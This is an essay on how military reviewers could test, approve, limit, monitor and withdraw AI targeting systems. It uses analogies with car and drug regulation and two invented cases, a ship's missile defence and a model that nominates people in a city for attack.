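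Testing has three phases. In the early phase, developers use simulations and closed tracks to find where the system fails. Carnegie Mellon University, where London and Danks both worked, compared this phase to pre-clinical trials. In the transitional phase, the car drives on real roads under close watch, first in easy conditions and then in harder ones. In the confirmatory phase, trained engineers supervise normal driving, log every time they have to intervene and measure how reliable the car is. The regulator then approves only the conditions in which the car met its benchmarks. London and Danks regard a claim such as two million miles without an accident as relatively uninformative, because it does not show where the car drove. The number of targets Maven has helped US forces to strike is uninformative for much the same reason.

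An army could begin with simulations and test ranges, then run the model on live data without acting on its output, and then use it where mistakes are least likely to hurt anyone. Davidovic and Regan recommend this kind of gradual approach and compare it to the training of hospital doctors, whose supervisors slowly let them take on riskier work. An army could also release some functions before others, for example by using a detector to count trucks for months before letting it nominate any for attack.

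In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues develop the idea further by proposing that regulators keep revising a list of which uses are permitted in which contexts. For example, a reviewer might approve a model for warning the crew in any sea, but not for firing in a busy strait. They think the FDA's procedures show that such a system can work, although software would need its own methods.

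The comparison with cars has one serious weakness, which is that nobody in a military review acts for the people under the drones. London and Danks admit that tests on public roads endanger people who never agreed to take part, and they rely on the regulator to step in on the public's behalf. In war, the reviewer works for the attacker, so an army should demand stronger evidence before the later phases than a road regulator would.

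### Eight steps for a reviewer

A reviewer can turn these considerations into a procedure. If she cannot complete a step, she should refuse the proposed use or narrow it until she can.

1. State the exact task and setting. "Find enemy vehicles" is too vague to test. "Mark truck-mounted launchers in daylight drone video of open farmland, for an analyst to check" is precise enough if several officers, given the same doubtful cases, agree on which ones it covers. If they disagree, the description needs more work. Boothby's Lieber Institute article notes that reviewers normally assess a weapon only for its intended circumstances of use, and that a change in these requires further legal advice. A vague description lets an army change the use without anyone noticing.

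2. Check that the tests covered the task and setting. The reviewer needs separate results for each condition, with the number of trials, and some of the scenes should include civilians who resemble the target. A single overall score is a bad sign, because it may hide a condition that nobody tried. If several models work in a chain, she needs results for the whole chain. Three models that are right 95%, 95% and 90% of the time are all right only about 81% of the time, if their errors are independent.

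3. Name the alternative and measure its error rate. Davidovic and Regan want testers to compare AI with people and with simpler systems that could do the same job. The best evidence comes from giving both the same cases, with the time and information they would have in use. Waiting for more evidence also counts as an alternative. The comparison fails if the army has measured the model's errors but only guessed at its analysts'.

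4. Test the model against an opponent who responds. Testers with access to the model should spend weeks trying to hide targets from it and to make it mark harmless things. The reviewer should look at the worst result they can reproduce, because an enemy will reproduce it too. A report that covers only weather and terrain is not enough.

5. Set limits of place, time, target type and number. Each limit should match something that testers measured, and the software should enforce it where possible. The limit on number depends on how many marks people can check properly. If commanders keep asking for exceptions, or the time spent on each check keeps falling, the limits are not working.

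6. Decide what the operator must observe. She needs to see whether the model is within its limits and, if there is time, some evidence about the target that does not come from the model. Testers can plant wrong marks among the right ones and count how many operators reject. If operators approve nearly all of them, their approval protects nobody.

7. Fix in advance what will trigger suspension and retesting. The reviewer should see written triggers and a working source of information about errors. If error reports have piled up while every unit went on using the model, the triggers have failed.

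8. Name who can withdraw the model. This person should not answer to the commanders who depend on it, and an exercise should show that every unit stops using it within hours of her order. Like the regulator that London and Danks imagine, she should be able to demand all the developer's data. If she needs the consent of the model's users before she can act, she does not really have the power to withdraw it.

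### Testing throughout the model's life

Davidovic and Regan call for "cradle to grave" testing, with clear rules about which tests to repeat after each kind of change. A new camera might require new detection tests but no new study of how operators use the screen, while use in a new country might require both. They would link these rules to the legal review, so that a change that requires more testing may also require new legal advice.

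The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, places, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, describes a hypothetical case that such rules can miss. Drones kill several civilians during a month of operations because the patterns on the region's traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, cause the software to misidentify the wearers. Testers had included local dress but not that angle. Kwik wants new knowledge like this to trigger a review too, even if neither the drones nor the region has changed since the last one.

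In the same case, each platoon might see one mistake and dismiss it as an accident. Kwik therefore wants units to report errors to each other as well as to their superiors. Once commanders see the pattern, they can reasonably stop using the drones, use them only where they have found no local civilians, or keep them for defence in places without civilians. But a commander who only checks that nobody nearby is wearing patterned clothes acts unreasonably, because nobody has yet shown that the clothes are causing the mistakes. Kwik wants commanders to assume the broadest plausible explanation until engineers can establish a narrower one.

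Kwik calls the whole process *iterative assessment*. Reviewers treat every approval as provisional, and they collect data from the field without waiting for complaints. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a similar process as one that "terminates yet starts again". *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) adds that a record of decisions should cover the system's whole life, which would help investigators find out who approved what. Kwik does not think the law clearly requires any of this, and he concedes that it takes staff and equipment that many armies lack.

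The trigger for suspending a model can be a count of its errors. Suppose an army accepts a vehicle detector if no more than 5% of its marks are wrong, and investigators check a random 50 marks each month. If the army suspends the detector whenever six or more of the 50 are wrong, it will suspend a detector with a 5% error rate in about 4% of months, and one whose error rate has risen to 15% in about 78% of months. A stricter trigger would catch more bad detectors but also suspend good ones more often.

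### First case: a ship's defence against missiles

The figures in this case and the next are invented. A frigate has a neural network that reads radar tracks and fires interceptors at any it classifies as missiles.

The task is to destroy missiles heading for the ship in open sea, while a warning of attack is in force. In her Technology and Society article, Cummings explains that armed forces automate such defences because people often cannot respond in time. She mentions a lag of about half a second between seeing a problem and acting on it. That lag alone would rarely matter. But if the radar first sees a missile at 20 km and the missile flies at 900 metres per second, the crew has only

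20,000 ÷ 900 ≈ 22 seconds

in which to notice it, agree on what it is and respond, perhaps to several missiles at once.

The tests included 300 missile approaches, 40 flown by target drones and the rest simulated. The network missed six. To look for false alarms, the navy ran it silently on patrolling ships while 30,000 civil aircraft passed, and later identified each one from flight records. The network would have fired at none of them, so by the rule of three the actual rate of false firing could still be as high as one in 10,000 aircraft.

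The alternative is the ship's older system, which follows written rules about speed and heading. It missed 30 of the same 300 missiles and also fired at none of the aircraft. The difference of 24 missiles between the two systems is much too large to be due to chance.

Testers who knew how the network had performed then designed 100 difficult approaches. The network missed 12 and the older system missed 20. The network also fired at 25 of 50 decoys. Firing at decoys in open sea endangers nobody directly, but a ship that wastes its interceptors may have none left for the next missile.

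The limits on the system's use matter more in this case than its average score. Suppose it wrongly fires on one civil aircraft in 10,000. In a busy strait that 50 civil aircraft cross each day, it would attack one every 200 days on average if the crew left it on. In cleared airspace, where perhaps 100 civil aircraft stray near the ship in a whole deployment, the risk of attacking one during that deployment would be at most about 1%. The navy also adds a short program, readable by anyone, that blocks fire at anything above 3,000 metres and still climbing. That rule would have protected the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

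The operator sees every track, the network's chosen target and whether the airspace notice is in force, and can use a switch to stop the system firing. In trials with planted errors, operators stopped nine out of ten false firings when they had a minute, but only two out of ten when they had 20 seconds. The reviewer therefore can't count on the operator to prevent a mistaken attack and has to rely on the limits.

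The reviewer approves the network for open sea, but in a busy strait it may only warn the crew. If the system fires even once at anything other than a missile or a decoy, it is suspended on every ship running the same version. It must be retested when it gets new software or when the enemy has a new type of missile. The captain can switch the system off on her own ship, and a test authority outside the fleet can withdraw it from every ship.

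### Second case: a model that nominates people in a city

An army is fighting in a city with 200,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters. A model scores every adult using phone records and movements, and nominates the highest scorers for attack.

The army first defines the task as finding members of the armed group. The reviewer rejects this because the group also employs clerks and cooks, who may not be lawful targets. The army changes the task to finding people who fight for the group, although its records often don't distinguish fighters from other members.

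The test set contained 100 fighters and 400 civilians from another city, and the right answers came mostly from intelligence files. The model found 80 of the fighters and wrongly flagged two of the civilians (0.5%). In the new city, the same rates would produce about 1,800 flags, of which 45% would be right. But two errors in 400 are compatible with a true error rate for civilians of about 1.6%, in which case only about 20% of the flags would be right. Many people in the new city have fled their homes, and the test set included no civilians who had.

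The alternative to the model is a team of analysts who nominate about five people a day after watching them and questioning informants. Nobody has measured how often the analysts are wrong, so nobody can say whether the model is an improvement. The reviewer therefore asks for an investigation of a random sample of the analysts' past nominations.

Testers asked 20 volunteers to copy the fighters' habits while avoiding the signs the model was thought to use. The model flagged six of them, but at its normal rate it would have flagged 16. The testers also gave ten other volunteers phones that had belonged to fighters, and the model flagged five. A fighter could therefore put a civilian in danger by selling him a phone.

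A proper check of one flagged person takes an analyst four hours. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day have 200 hours between them, enough to check 50 people a day, so checking 1,800 would take 36 days. If a commander wanted the list within a week, the analysts could spend only about 47 minutes on each flagged person.

An analyst who properly checks a model's nomination looks for independent evidence, such as video of the nominated man carrying a rocket. If she finds such a video, it justifies the attack, and the nomination only helped her decide where to look. If she finds no such evidence, the nomination alone does not justify an attack.

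The reviewer can write down conditions for suspending the model and name someone to withdraw it, but these steps work only if investigators can learn who was killed. They cannot reach most of the city, so error rates of 5% and 50% might produce the same reports. She therefore refuses to approve the model as a basis for attack.

She might instead consider using the model only to set the order in which analysts read files. This resembles following up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, though being watched by an army is more dangerous. Analysts who know the model has flagged a man may also interpret his innocent behaviour as suspicious, and testers could measure this effect in a randomised trial on old files. The new use would need its own review.

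### Labels for the two models

The reviewer can put her decisions on one page, in the way that a drug label tells doctors what the trials support.

| | Missile defence | Nominating people |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Firing at missiles that approach the ship | None for attack; choosing which files to read first, if new tests support it |
| Place and time | Open sea and cleared airspace, during an attack warning | None until testers have data from this city |
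| Exclusions | Boats, piloted aircraft, and automatic fire in busy straits or near airports | Any strike that counts a flag as evidence |
| Test results | Missed 6 of 300 missiles; fired at 0 of 30,000 aircraft | Found 80 of 100 fighters; flagged 2 of 400 civilians, all in another city |
| Warnings | Fires at half of decoys; operators rarely stop a fast mistake | Most flags may be wrong; second-hand phones cause false alarms |
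| Suspend if | It fires at anything except a missile or decoy | Investigators cannot check a random sample of flags |
| Who can withdraw it | Captain, for one ship; test authority, for all | Test authority |
| Tests expire | After 12 months, or on any new software or missile type | After 30 days |

A drug has an expiry date because it decays. Test results for a frozen model need one too, because the model stays the same while its surroundings change. The reviewer should base the date on how quickly performance has fallen before. If a detector finds 91% of launchers at first, loses two percentage points a month and must find at least 85%, its test results expire after three months. The reviewer should extend the date only on the basis of new test results.

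Both models are opaque, so the different verdicts must rest on other differences between the cases. A missile can be recognized by how it moves, but a phone record does not show whether the phone's owner fights. The navy can easily find out what each aircraft was, and it can use the system where there are hardly any civilians, but the army can do neither in the city. The sailors also bear much of the risk if the network misses a missile, whereas the people whom the city model flags bear the risk of its mistakes without having agreed to it.

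The verdicts would change with the facts. The missile defence would fail the review if it were used beside an airport. A model that marked only people filmed firing a rocket might pass. If the army tested its analysts and found that they were wrong more often than the model on the same cases, the reviewer would have to reconsider the analysts' methods too.

### Urgency, secrecy and paperwork

Commanders may object that they cannot wait for all this. American officials are already trying to move faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for weapons that destroy drones. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a new Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar aim, because officials think buying procedures have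 not kept pace with technology. Boothby expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that seems to give them a significant advantage.

Delay can lead to deaths, a problem medicine has also faced. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine on limited evidence for some hospital patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation in June, when better evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work. An army could also issue a narrow label quickly, covering one place for a few weeks, and withdraw it as soon as the results were bad. This would work much better for the ship than for the city, where the army might never see the bad results.

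Haste can also make the model itself less accurate. In another of Kwik's hypothetical cases, officers under pressure type urgent questions to a large language model that helps them analyse targets. The model then favours speed over accuracy and misidentifies civilians, which it had not done in calmer tests. Reviewers should therefore test such systems with users who are in a hurry. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* warns that states may also rush untested weapons into service because they fear their rivals are doing so.

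Secrecy may justify withholding the label's warnings from the public, but not from commanders. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes that states publish how they test such systems without revealing technical details, and perhaps let outsiders observe a system in operation. London and Danks would let a regulator see companies' private data in confidence. Neither fully replaces open publication, which lets critics find mistakes that officials missed.

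The most worrying objection is that the label could become a formality. American doctors may legally prescribe a drug for conditions not on its label. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that they did so in about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs, usually with little scientific support. Because a person being targeted, unlike a patient, cannot question the decision, a targeting label needs to be more binding than a drug label, preferably enforced by software that will not run outside the label's limits.

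People must also have the means to enforce it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require systems to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene. The bill would also create a store of reports on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Cummings would also put pressure on American weapons companies by ending their protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

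An inspector could tell fairly easily whether the procedure had become a formality by looking for reviewers who never refuse anything, expiry dates that officials extend without new tests, and operators who approve errors planted to test them.

### Who needs to understand what

Davidovic and Regan point out that people need explanations for different purposes. The designer needs them to diagnose faults. She should run experiments to learn as much as possible about what the network responds to.

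The reviewer needs to know what testers tried, how many times, and what they left out. She needs enough statistics to see that two errors in 400 is weak evidence about 199,000 civilians, but she does not have to follow the network's arithmetic. She also needs the designer's findings, so she can ask for tests on anything that might cause the model to make errors.

The commander has to know whether the model's label covers today's situation, how often the model is likely to be wrong there, and what else she could use. She still has to judge whether the attack is lawful. An operator needs to know what the model's marks mean, since "vehicle" does not mean "enemy vehicle", and should have practised with the model's typical mistakes. She must also know how to stop the model and be sure that nobody will punish her for doing so.

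Knowing how a model works would change the reviewer's decision in some cases. If engineers found that the missile defence relied on a radar echo from one type of missile engine, she would restrict it to missiles with that engine, despite its good score. If they found that a model scored people partly by ethnic group, she should refuse it. Such knowledge could also justify wider use. In Kwik's drone case, if engineers proved that the fault came from one clothing pattern at one angle, commanders could lift a broad ban sooner.

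Understanding the mechanism would probably make less difference for the model in the city. Engineers might discover that a flag depended mostly on whether someone had changed phones, and the reviewer could then add a warning or reject the model. But even with a complete account of the network, she would not know which of the people who changed phones were fighters.
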